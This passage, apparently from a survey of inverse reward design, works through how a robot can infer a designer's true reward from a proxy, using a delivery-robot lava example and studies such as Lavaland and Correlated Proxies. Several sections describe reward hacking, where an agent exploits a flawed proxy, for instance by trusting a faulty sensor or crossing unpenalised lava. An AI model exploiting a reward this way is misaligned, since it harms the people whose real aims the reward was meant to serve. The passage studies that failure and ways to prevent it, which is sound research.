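The same difficulty affects other uses of the formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a program that guesses people's favourite pets. If people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, the formula gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of one half each. Adding "feline" as a third answer changes the probabilities to one third each, although people's preferences haven't changed. Luce's axiom forces this result because it keeps the odds between "dog" and "cat" even.

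Xu and colleagues also show this problem in an experiment with language models. Developers commonly train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on records of which answers people preferred. In the experiment, each question had one answer from GPT-3.5, typically short, and three from GPT-4, typically more informative. The reward model learned to score GPT-3.5 higher even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers. This can happen if, for example, 70% of people prefer the GPT-4 style and choose among its three answers at random. Each of those answers then gets about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

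Near-copies of an answer can change the learned reward even when people compare only two answers at a time. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romance highest, but one trained after they added near-copies of some descriptions scored art highest. When they gave each description less weight the more it resembled others, the scores were roughly the same with or without the copies. They note that their example does not establish how often such copies matter in practice.

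Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, developed a similar correction for robots that learn from human movements. LESS stands for "limiting errors due to similar selections". Their model divides the weight of each option by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(option) ∝ exp(reward of the option) ÷ the sum of its similarity to every option in the set

The similarity between two trajectories is highest when their features are identical and falls towards zero as the features move apart. If a hundred options are exact duplicates, each gets a hundredth of the weight it would have had alone, so together they count as one.

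We can apply this to proxies by measuring similarity between the routes they produce. With the original three proxies, "length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" both produce the dirt route, so each gets half the usual weight. The posterior is 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, the same as when the lava proxy was unavailable. Adding more dirt-route proxies doesn't change it.

Bobu and colleagues tested their model, LESS, on people who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% took the left one. Other participants saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, with 37 people in the second group,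 a moderate error in LESS would be hard to detect. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

The correction changes how much a robot learns from each demonstration. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible ones, because those alternatives add to the denominator, and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues compared the stability of the Boltzmann model and LESS by having twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeating the inference with different random samples of the movements they could have made. With one demonstration at a time, LESS usually gave more consistent answers when the samples were small. With all twelve demonstrations together, the Boltzmann model was more consistent because the few unusual demonstrations dominated its answer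 every time, but this doesn't mean its answer was correct.

A robot that uses the correction for proxies also needs information about which differences the designer cares about, or at least notices. Two dirt routes of the same length count as duplicates under our three features, but a designer may notice that one of them passes the kitchen window.

### A penalty the designer could not write

Removing the lava proxy had only a small effect in Situation 1, where there is no lava. Now suppose the designer also foresees Situation 2. She knows her robot will meet lava there, which she doesn't want, but her software still has no lava setting. Each proxy's score is now the sum of its scores in the two situations.

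Both available proxies send the robot across the lava in Situation 2, which loses her 13 points either way. "Length only" scores −8 − 13 = −21 and "length and grass" scores −6 − 13 = −19. The gap is still two points, so she writes "length and grass" with probability 0.881, as before. The same cancellation occurs for the other two true rewards, so the posterior remains 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. Her foresight doesn't affect her choice of proxy because neither option avoids the lava.

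If the lava setting had been available, its absence from the proxy would have been strong evidence that the designer does not mind lava. A missing penalty can therefore be uninformative either because the designer never expected the situation or because she expected it but could not write the penalty.

Even when the second reason applies, the robot may still be able to avoid harm if it can consider true rewards that go beyond the designer's vocabulary. In one simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw sensor readings for each cell and no indicator for any type of terrain. To model a designer who forgot that lava might exist, they fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of only grass, dirt and target cells. Many other rewards on the raw readings fitted the training garden equally well, and some of them penalised lava. A robot that planned for the worst of these rewards avoided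 the lava.

The robot did less well when the designer defined her reward using the output of a program that classified every cell as grass, dirt or target. The program sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target. The robot's inference used the same labels, so it had to recover the uncertainty about lava from distorted information.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

A realistic candidate set is enormous. A designer who gives each of twenty features a whole-number weight from −9 to 9 has about 4 × 10²⁵ proxies to choose from, and computing the normalising sum requires planning under each one.

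Statisticians can often avoid such sums by using a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves at random among hypotheses and uses only the ratios of their probabilities, so any factor that all hypotheses share cancels out. The normalising sum does not cancel, because it differs between true rewards. In Situation 1 with three proxies and β = 1, it is about 0.023 for "length only" and 0.005 for the other two. In *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) call such a problem doubly intractable, because an exact answer would require infinitely many random moves, and each move requires an infeasible calculation.

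The trajectory that a proxy produces does not depend on what the designer truly wants, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each proxy and reuse the stored trajectory to evaluate every candidate true reward. The amount of planning is then proportional to the number of proxies, which is still infeasible for 4 × 10²⁵ of them.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summed over a random sample of proxies instead, they found that it helped to add the candidate true reward itself to the sample each time. In the delivery robot example, suppose the sample contains only the two dirt-route proxies. The sum then has no term for the short route, so "length and grass" seems equally likely under every true reward and the robot learns nothing. If we add each candidate to its own sum, the sum for "length only" includes the proxy that a designer with that true reward would have preferred. The posterior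 becomes 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, fairly close to the exact 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

Their other approximation, the sum over trajectories, gave the delivery robot 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 at β = 1. We got the same values by removing the lava proxy, because the sum counts the dirt route once, however many proxies lead to it, and removing the proxy also left the route counted once. In a larger garden, however, many nearly identical trajectories would bring the duplication back. Bobu and colleagues designed their correction for this problem.

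Treating one choice as β demonstrations can also overstate the evidence, because a high β should mean that the designer chose carefully, not that she chose many times. The fourth possible true reward from the previous section, (−1, −1, 0), leaves the designer indifferent between the two routes. At β = 5, its exact posterior is 0.25. Under the approximation, the robot instead updates as if it had seen five separate demonstrations, all on the dirt route. An indifferent person would choose that route all five times with probability 1/32, and the posterior drops to 0.03.

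### Offering a small menu

Both approximations still rely on a guess about which rewards the designer could have written. Mindermann and colleagues avoid the guess by having the agent show the designer a short list of proxies, which they call a query, and ask which works best in the training environment. The candidate set is then known, and the normalising sum has only a few terms.

A small menu can also reveal more than a free choice. When a perfectly rational designer chooses freely from N proxies, the agent learns only which one is best, so there are at most N possible answers. A series of choices between two proxies at a time can reveal her entire ranking, and there are up to N! possible rankings (about 3.6 million for ten proxies). These choices reveal more because she has to compare behaviours that she would never have chosen freely.

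In the flight-booking example from the first section, the designer stopped adjusting her reward once the program picked the $7 nonstop flight, and her dislike of overnight flights never came up. Mindermann and colleagues' method would then offer her two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads the program to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight. The program can infer that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

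The method selects menus by expected information gain, which is how much the designer's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the true reward. Finding the best menu of a given size would mean trying every combination of proxies, so the program builds the menu one proxy at a time, adding whichever most increases the expected information gain. In the main tests, it draws from a random pool of only 100 proxies. Because many proxies produce the same behaviour, this small pool still covers most of the available behaviours.

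Mindermann and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated tasks. In one, a program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Each run had a single training environment and 20 queries. Simulated designers answered the queries according to the Boltzmann formula. After each answer, the experimenters measured how much reward the agent lost in new environments by acting on its current beliefs.

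For the first query, larger menus were better, and choosing from all proxies was best. But after as few as five queries, small menus of randomly selected proxies led to better behaviour in new environments than repeated free choice. By then the agent had a rough estimate of the best behaviour, and another free choice mostly confirmed it. Menus that the program selected for information gain did considerably better than random ones, and the one-at-a-time procedure did as well as a search through 10,000 random menus.

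People can find it hard to compare two rewards that differ in many ways, so Mindermann and colleagues also tried queries in which the designer adjusts one to three weights while the program holds the others fixed. These worked even when the true reward included interactions between features that the designer's linear proxies could not express, provided the agent allowed for such interactions. When the agent instead assumed that the true reward was linear, it became very certain of its answer and performed badly in new environments.

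The simulated designers were equally accurate with large and small menus, and the agent knew their exact β. Mindermann and colleagues suspect that real people choose better from a short list, which would strengthen the case for small menus, but they did not test this.

No menu can reveal the designer's preference about a feature that is missing from the training environment. In Situation 1, every query leaves "length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" tied. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore collects environments that the agent meets in use and has the designer answer the same query separately for each. For the delivery robot, this would mean asking her to choose between the two proxies in Situation 2. A designer who minds lava would pick the proxy with the lava penalty with probability 0.999, and one who wants "length and grass" would pick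 it with probability 0.05. The agent plans cautiously until it has the answers, and in simulations the method adapted quickly to features the agent had not met before.

Some automated systems produce an explicit candidate set for other reasons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for a car-racing game, and the system trains an agent on each of the most promising ones. A model that can interpret video then compares every pair of agents, and a person gives feedback on the winner. Someone interpreting the winning reward later could look up the rewards it was chosen over. But the video model's comparisons determined the winner, so the choice is evidence about the person's aims only to the extent that she would have ranked the agents the same way.

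### When the robot assumes the wrong candidate set

Most designers leave no record of the candidate rewards they chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

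A reward designer can make the same kind of omission. Suppose she wants "length and grass" but never thinks of penalising grass, and writes "length only". If the robot knew this was the only proxy she had considered, it would keep the probability of each of the three true rewards at one third. If it instead assumes she considered all three proxies, it gives "length only" a probability of 0.86 and "length and grass", the reward she wants, only 0.07.

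Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by two properties. The letter in the table below indicates whether the best option was available to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's assumptions (B). The number indicates whether the robot's assumed set omits real options (1), includes imaginary ones (2), or does both (3). B1 cannot occur, because a set that only omits real options contains no imaginary ones.

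The tests of these classes used simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with lava. Regret here is the reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Class | Best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Too confident | 0.04 |
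| A2 | Yes | Too large | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Wrong in both directions | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Wrong in both directions | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The errors did little harm as long as the person could choose the best option. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the person's real set and the robot's assumed one turns each class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set, the expected regret is zero.

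B3 had by far the worst average regret, but this was due to a few very bad cases, and its median regret was zero. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person rejected, so her choice still looks better than some of the alternatives. In B3, the options she rejected may all be missing. Her choice can then be the worst one in the robot's set, and the robot concludes that she wants the opposite of what she wants. In one example, a simulated person could choose between only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained neither the other poor route nor anything worse, so the robot inferred that she was trying to maximise both the length of her route and the amount of lava on it.

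Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is reasonable advice for demonstrations, but risky for interpreting a missing penalty. In the earlier example, the designer foresees Situation 2 and minds lava, but has no lava setting. If the robot assumes that she had one, it treats the omission as deliberate. It then gives "length, grass and lava" a probability of about 0.001, instead of the 0.47 it would give with the correct candidate set, and drives across the lava. Assuming a larger set causes this B2 error. The experiments drew most choice sets at random, so they would not show how often real designers are in this position.

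A more cautious robot would be uncertain about the candidate set itself. Suppose it thinks the designer was equally likely to have a lava setting or not, whatever her true reward. It averages the two likelihoods for each true reward, and the posterior becomes 0.08, 0.61 and 0.31. The last figure is just above the 0.3 at which the detour becomes worthwhile, so the robot avoids the lava.

Those odds are difficult to learn from her choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who compare pairs of options with limited attention. They may choose each option about half the time because the two are almost equally good, or because an important difference between them is hard to notice. Xing proves that even unlimited data on such choices generally cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. Response times can help. In a set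 of visual comparisons, they carried information about the size of the difference that individual answers did not. A log of the reward terms that a designer opened, tried or deleted might also help identify her candidate set.

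## Which situations did the designer have in mind?

Even a designer who could write any penalty would write only the ones she saw a reason for, based on the situations she thought about. Inverse reward design depends on this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the proxy tends to work well in the designer's training environment, but they assume nothing about how well it works elsewhere.

The anticipated situations are the environments the designer tested or had in mind when she chose the proxy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a company that makes household robots. The company builds a giant warehouse that imitates the range of homes its customers might have, and its roboticists work on the reward until the robot behaves well there. Then the robot goes to real homes that the roboticists have never seen. *Simplifying Reward Design through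 Divide-and-Conquer* has a similar example of someone who designs a self-driving car's reward in clear weather and never specifies that the car should slow down on a wet road.

As with lava in Situation 1, the robot can't tell whether the designer meant the weight of a feature that never appears in the anticipated situations. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that this is harmless as long as the robot stays in the same environment. If a robot learns to bake a cake in one kitchen and will only bake there, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are interchangeable. A different kitchen may offer options that the first one lacked, and the two rewards may then lead to different behaviour.

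### Lavaland

The delivery robot's garden is a much reduced version of Lavaland, the simulated grid that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for their experiments. A robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. It should get there quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters compared inverse reward design with a literal reading of the proxy by counting the runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

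They built four versions. In the first, which tests for side effects, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. The training maps have no lava, so the robot can't infer anything about lava's weight from the proxy, just as in Situation 1.

The second version simulates reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors each classify every cell as grass, dirt or target, and during training they always agree. Their readings for "target" are x₁ and x₂. While these are equal, the reward w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ depends on the weights only through their sum, so the designer could have put all the weight on either sensor or divided it between them. On the test map, one sensor classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as a target. A literal robot may head for the lava if its proxy relies on the wrong sensor. A robot that considers every division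 of the weights can't be sure of the reward for a cell on which the sensors disagree, and it goes to the target that both of them recognise.

The remaining two versions hide the terrain types, as the previous section described. In one, the designer fits her reward to raw sensor readings, and in the other she defines it on a classifier's labels.

Inverse reward design reduced both side effects and reward hacking, and it did about as well with raw readings as when the robot had a feature for lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method, including the literal one. A map has many lava cells, so there was a fair chance that the classifier would mistake at least one of them for a target. The inference was also harder. The robot looked for rewards that are weighted sums of the raw readings, but the training behaviour came from planning on labels, which are not weighted sums of readings.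 The robot therefore had to find a reward that roughly reproduced the behaviour and also work out which other rewards would fit equally well. Finding the first reward was easy when the designer's own reward was a weighted sum of readings.

Even with the posterior, the robot can still enter the lava if it maximises expected reward. This amounts to planning with the average of the possible rewards, and if lava is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of rewards from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them. This method needs a reference point, because "worst" depends on which outcome counts as zero. The best of the three they tried was the average of the features the robot would have met in training, which makes the robot keep to familiar terrain when it is unsure. They suspect this worked because their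 test maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

The robot in Lavaland also has a large advantage because it knows exactly which map the designer used. In the first two versions the experimenters drew the proxy at random, so nobody had overlooked lava or decided that it was harmless. The experiments therefore support the method for a robot that knows its designer never considered lava, but a robot in use would often have to find out whether its designer had.

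### When a missing penalty is evidence

Suppose the delivery robot's designer has both situations in mind and could have written any of the three proxies. She chooses one reward for both gardens, so each proxy's score is now the sum of its scores in Situation 1 and Situation 2. At β = 1, the scores lead to these probabilities of writing "length and grass":

| True reward | Score of "length only" | Score of "length and grass" | Score of "length, grass and lava" | Probability of writing "length and grass" |
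|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −7 | −9 | −12 | 0.118 |
| Length and grass | −11 | −9 | −12 | 0.844 |
| Length, grass and lava | −21 | −19 | −12 | 0.0009 |

The posterior is 0.12 for "length only", 0.88 for "length and grass" and 0.001 for "length, grass and lava". When the designer considered only Situation 1, the last two were tied at 0.45. The proxy is the same, but the robot now treats the missing lava penalty as deliberate and crosses the lava.

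Even the worst-case planning from Lavaland would rarely prevent this. A robot that draws 100 rewards from this posterior has only about a 9% chance of drawing "length, grass and lava", and if it doesn't, no reward in its sample penalises lava.

The implication of "some of the apples are red" depends on context in the same way. The remark implies that the others are not red if the speaker has looked through the whole crate, but not if she has seen only the top layer.

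How much a robot can learn from a missing penalty also depends on how careful the designer is. If she is careless (β = 0.1), the posterior is 0.34, 0.39 and 0.26, because she might well have left out a penalty she needed. A robot that maximises expected reward still crosses the lava, because 0.26 is slightly below the threshold of 0.3.

Under the Boltzmann model, a designer's mistakes become exponentially less likely as they lose her more reward. Leaving out the lava penalty loses a designer who minds lava seven points, and the model gives this omission a probability of about 1 in 1,100. If she minded lava ten times as much, with a weight of −100, the omission would lose her 97 points, and its probability would drop to about 1 in 10⁴². So the worse lava would be for her, the more certain the robot becomes that she didn't forget it. This is reasonable if she watched the robot cross lava and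 then left the reward alone. But the model poorly describes a designer who never thought of lava, because what she fails to think of doesn't depend on how bad it would be.

### When the robot does not know what she anticipated

A robot can allow for both kinds of designer by assigning a probability to each. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the designer considered lava, whatever her true reward. It averages the two likelihoods for each true reward, and the posterior becomes 0.11, 0.65 and 0.23. Raising the lava weight to −100 no longer changes the posterior much, because half of the designers who mind lava never consider it and still write "length and grass" as often as before.

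The robot still crosses the lava at 0.23. It takes the detour only if it assigns a probability below 35% to the designer having considered lava. The decision therefore depends on this estimate, but the proxy contains almost no information about whether she considered lava. Reading "length and grass" only lowers the probability from 50% to 48%.

Stranger still, if she had written the lava penalty, the robot's probability that she considered lava would stay at 50%, and "length, grass and lava" would get a posterior of only 0.70. This is the same oddity as in Situation 1, where the model lets a designer who has never thought of lava assign it −10.

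We can remove this oddity by letting the candidate set depend on the anticipated situations. A designer who doesn't think of lava can then write only "length only" or "length and grass", while one who does can write any of the three. If she writes the lava penalty, the robot knows she thought of lava and gives "length, grass and lava" a probability of 0.95. If she writes "length and grass", the posterior is 0.08, 0.61 and 0.31, and the robot takes the detour. The probability of "length, grass and lava" rises from 0.23 to 0.31 because a designer who overlooks lava can no longer add the penalty by accident, so she writes "length and grass" more often. These figures match those in the previous section for a robot that did not know whether its designer had a lava setting, so it is hard for the robot to distinguish a designer who can't write a penalty from one who never thinks of it.

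Records such as a simulator's log can help, because they show which gardens the designer tested, though not which ones she only imagined. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the robot choose some of the tests. They assume a collection of development environments too large for anyone to test exhaustively, such as the recordings from several million miles of driving. The robot searches this collection for the environment where it would learn the most about the true reward from the designer's answer, and asks her for a reward that works there too. For the delivery robot, that would be Situation 2. The robot then knows that she has considered it, so a missing penalty becomes informative. As He and Dragan acknowledge, this only works well if the collection includes everything the robot will meet in use, since the robot cannot ask about lava if no development environment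 contains it.

### One reward for all situations, or one for each

The calculation for two situations assumed that the designer made a single choice and judged it by the total true reward across both gardens:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × (score in Situation 1 + score in Situation 2))

He and Dragan use this likelihood for a designer who must find one reward that works in every environment she has seen so far. The likelihood allows for compromise, since a proxy that does badly in one garden can still be the best choice if it does well enough in the other.

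A designer can also write a separate reward for each situation, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. If her choices are independent of one another once we know her true reward, the robot can compute a Boltzmann probability for each, with its own denominator, and multiply them:

P(both proxies | true reward) = P(first proxy | true reward, Situation 1) × P(second proxy | true reward, Situation 2)

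If the delivery robot's designer writes "length and grass" for both gardens, the posterior at β = 1 is 0.185 for "length only", 0.813 for "length and grass" and 0.002 for "length, grass and lava". For a single choice, the corresponding probabilities are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.001. Both likelihoods almost rule out "length, grass and lava", but they give different probabilities for "length only".

The two likelihoods have the same numerator, because multiplying exponentials adds the scores, but different denominators. The product is the probability that a designer who chooses twice writes the same proxy both times. A designer who wants "length only" does so 44% of the time, because that proxy is best in both gardens. One who wants "length and grass" does so only 27% of the time, because she might equally well write "length, grass and lava" in Situation 1 and "length only" in Situation 2. A repeated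 proxy is therefore some evidence for "length only", but only if the designer chose twice. If she had to use one reward for both gardens, the repetition is not evidence, and the single-choice likelihood is correct.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* nevertheless uses the product for both kinds of designer. To compare separate rewards with the usual single reward, the paper also treats the single reward as evidence, and it models the designer of that reward as if she had chosen the same proxy afresh in each environment. The paper calls this a simple model. In our example, this simplification would make little practical difference, but its effect can grow with the number of situations.

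For instance, suppose a designer writes "length and grass" once for five gardens that all look like Situation 1. Suppose also that the possible true rewards include the fourth one from earlier, (−1, −1, 0), which leaves her indifferent among the three proxies. The posterior of this true reward is 0.25 under the single-choice likelihood, which counts her choice once, and 0.08 under the product, which counts it five times.

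With separate rewards, the designer doesn't need to find one set of numbers that works everywhere. In the paper's user studies, people found designing separate rewards faster and easier. These rewards can also differ without contradicting each other. Suppose she writes "length and grass" for Situation 1 and "length only" for Situation 2. The second proxy leaves out grass, but Situation 2 has no grass, and either proxy would send the robot across the lava there. The posterior is therefore the same as if she had written "length and grass" twice.

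Real conflicts are harder to handle. Suppose she writes "length and grass" for one garden and "length only" for another, and both look like Situation 1. One of the two must be a mistake, whatever she wants. At β = 5, the probability of this pair is below 1 in 20,000 under every candidate true reward. After scaling to add up to one, the posterior is 0.67 for "length only" and 0.17 for each of the other two candidates, which gives no sign that the model fits the evidence badly. "Length only" leads just because one proxy produces the grass route and two produce the dirt route.

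Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when two sources of evidence conflict because the model of at least one of them is wrong, every candidate reward has a low likelihood, and the result after scaling is probably meaningless. They think an agent should then become less certain. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The available flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and last nine, five, two and one hours respectively. They think the assistant should keep some probability on rewards that favour each flight, including the middle two, which neither piece of evidence points to, and ask Alice before booking.

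Multitask Inverse Reward Design assumes that each of the two conflicting rewards works well for its own task. It then looks for rewards that would explain behaviour in between what the two produce. But an agent that treats every disagreement as a reason for doubt learns less from a designer whose proxies are mostly right.

### How far ahead did she look?

So far, the designer has either considered a situation or not. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, describe a speaker who sees one situation in front of her and has a rough idea of what might come later. They study language, but treat an utterance as a kind of proxy reward, which the speaker picks for the behaviour it will cause. Its value to her is

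reward in the present situation + (H − 1) × average reward in future situations

The horizon, H, is the number of situations in which the listener will act on what the speaker said. When H = 1, she cares only about the present situation, and the formula reduces to ordinary reward design for a single known environment.

Their example is a guide who helps someone pick mushrooms. Each patch contains three of nine kinds, and a mushroom's value depends on features such as its colour and whether it has spots. The guide can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which states the value of one feature. In simulations, guides with a short horizon often gave instructions, which are useless in patches without the named mushroom. Guides with a horizon above two used only descriptions.

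We can give the delivery robot's designer a horizon too. Suppose she has Situation 1 in front of her and expects one in ten later gardens to look like Situation 2 and the rest to look like Situation 1. If she writes "length and grass" at β = 1, the posterior depends on H as follows:

| Horizon | Length only | Length and grass | Length, grass and lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
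| 2 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The further ahead the designer looked, the more a robot can infer from the missing lava penalty. A robot that assumes she had a horizon of four crosses the lava. If she was only thinking of the first garden, the robot has mistaken an oversight for a decision. Sumers and colleagues found the same danger in their simulations. When the speaker had a horizon of one and the listener assumed a longer one, the listener generalised too far and did worse than if it had taken the speaker's words literally.

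Their solution is to infer the horizon and the reward together. The listener considers several horizons, computes the likelihood of the utterance under each, and averages. In the simulations, this made the listener more conservative but avoided the losses from assuming the wrong horizon.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, then tried this with people. The 99 participants whose data they kept acted as mushroom guides for tourists, and the experimenters told them how many patches each tourist would visit (a horizon of one, two or four). Almost all of them used both instructions and descriptions, and they favoured instructions only when the horizon was one. The experimenters scored each way of interpreting the advice by the average reward it would earn in future patches. A listener that took the advice literally earned 0.79. One that always assumed a horizon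 of one earned 0.83, one that always assumed four earned 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. This was slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), which suggests that people didn't plan exactly as far ahead as they had been told to.

This works because the form of the advice reveals the horizon. "Pick the spotted red one" is about the patch in view, while "spots are good" is meant to apply to later patches too. A numerical reward has only one form, so its form can't reveal the horizon. If the delivery robot starts with equal probabilities for the four horizons in the table, those probabilities are still between 22% and 28% after it reads "length and grass". It gives "length, grass and lava" a posterior of 0.24 and crosses the lava. A designer could reveal her horizon by attaching a note to the reward listing the gardens it is for, and this may be more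 useful than a better inference method.

The two papers also differ in how they scale the value of an utterance. *How to talk so AI will learn* divides it by H, which makes it an average over situations instead of a total. This doesn't change which utterance is best, but it does change the chance of a mistake. With a total, a designer who expects ten gardens has more at stake than one who expects two, so she makes fewer mistakes. With an average, she is equally likely to make a mistake in both cases. For the delivery robot at a horizon of ten, the average gives "length, grass and lava" a posterior of 0.34, where the total gave 0.002. The robot would take the detour under one version and cross the lava under the other. This is the problem of β's missing scale again, and to settle it we would need data on how designers' care changes with the number of situations.

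### Imagined behaviour

A designer who imagines the right situation can still imagine the wrong behaviour in it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and write a reward that captures their objective for that behaviour. Its example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to keep human traffic moving. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. This is sensible as long as everyone drives roughly as people do, because faster traffic then means shorter commutes.

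One definition of a proxy reward uses a base policy, which represents typical behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. The definition also covers rewards learned from human ratings, where the base policy is the one that produced the rated behaviour.

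Laidlaw and colleagues' designer checks only that the proxy gives sensible numbers to behaviour she already has in mind, whereas the designer in inverse reward design judges a proxy by what a robot does when it optimises that proxy. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants it to avoid lava and expects both situations equally often, but pictures the robot as a human courier, who sometimes cuts across the grass and never walks through lava. "Length and grass" and "length, grass and lava" give the same reward for every trip the courier makes, so their correlation is 1, and she has no reason to add a lava penalty even though she knows the lava is there. A robot that learns she considered Situation 2 would therefore be wrong to conclude that she doesn't mind it walking through lava.

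The designer may also miss an exception that is rare. If the courier crosses grass on 25% of his trips and lava on 1%, the trip-by-trip correlation between the two rewards is still 0.52, so "length and grass" still qualifies as a proxy. But a robot that optimises it crosses the lava every time it meets Situation 2, and its average true reward is −9.5, compared with the courier's −6.57. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of drop below the base policy.

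They found the same pattern in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in a language model trained on human feedback. The proxy and the true reward were correlated under a suitable base policy, and the correlation broke down when an agent optimised the proxy. This supports their definition as a description of proxies that fail, but it is weaker evidence about what the designers had imagined, because the researchers chose the base policies themselves.

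The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the agent for straying from the states and actions that the base policy visits, rather than inferring the true reward. They prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same assumption but is closer to the worst-case planning in Lavaland. It trains the agent against all rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the proxy, instead of the proxy alone. For the delivery robot, these would include rewards with a heavy penalty for lava, whether or not the designer had thought of Situation 2.

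### A designer who does not know the environment

To prove their lower bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer does not tailor her reward to the environment in which the agent acts. This means that if we already know what she wants, we learn nothing more about that environment from seeing which proxy she wrote.

The delivery robot's designer would violate this condition if she knew which garden the robot was going to. Suppose she minds lava and β = 1. She writes "length and grass" 47% of the time if she tunes the reward for Situation 1, but less than 0.1% of the time if she tunes it for Situation 2. Anyone who knew her true reward and read "length and grass" could then conclude that the robot was almost certainly in the garden without lava, where leaving lava out of the reward does no harm. Marklund and colleagues' condition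 rules out this inference.

The condition does not rule out a training environment. In his AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a designer who sees the training environment but does not know where the robot will go afterwards. If the training environment is unrelated to the later one, her proxy satisfies the condition. Inverse reward design differs from Marklund and colleagues' model in what the agent does with the proxy. In inverse reward design, the agent knows the training environment and can discount weights that had no effect there, whereas the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model lacks this information and maximises the proxy.

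Their theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. Together, the two assumptions mean that neither the designer's wishes nor her proxy contains any information about which outcomes the agent can reach. The bound is the product of two factors, which Marklund and colleagues interpret as the information needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. She has to identify many because she can't tell which will be attainable, and this accounts for much of the bound's size. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that she might need millions or billions of outcomes.

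If the designer knew the environment, and each policy had a single certain outcome there, she would only have to identify one safe outcome that the agent could reach, and the second factor would fall to one. So the result applies most strongly to an agent that goes far beyond the situations its designer anticipated, and much less to a robot that stays in the garden where she tested it. Consistent with this, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer should keep revising the reward while the agent acts, because she can then respond to the agent's actual environment.

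## What did the designer assume about the agent that would optimise the reward?

A designer who wants her robot to stay off the grass must predict how it will respond to a grass penalty. The same proxy can therefore mean different things depending on what she expects the robot to do. In the example so far, the delivery robot's designer has expected it to take whichever route scores higher under the proxy.

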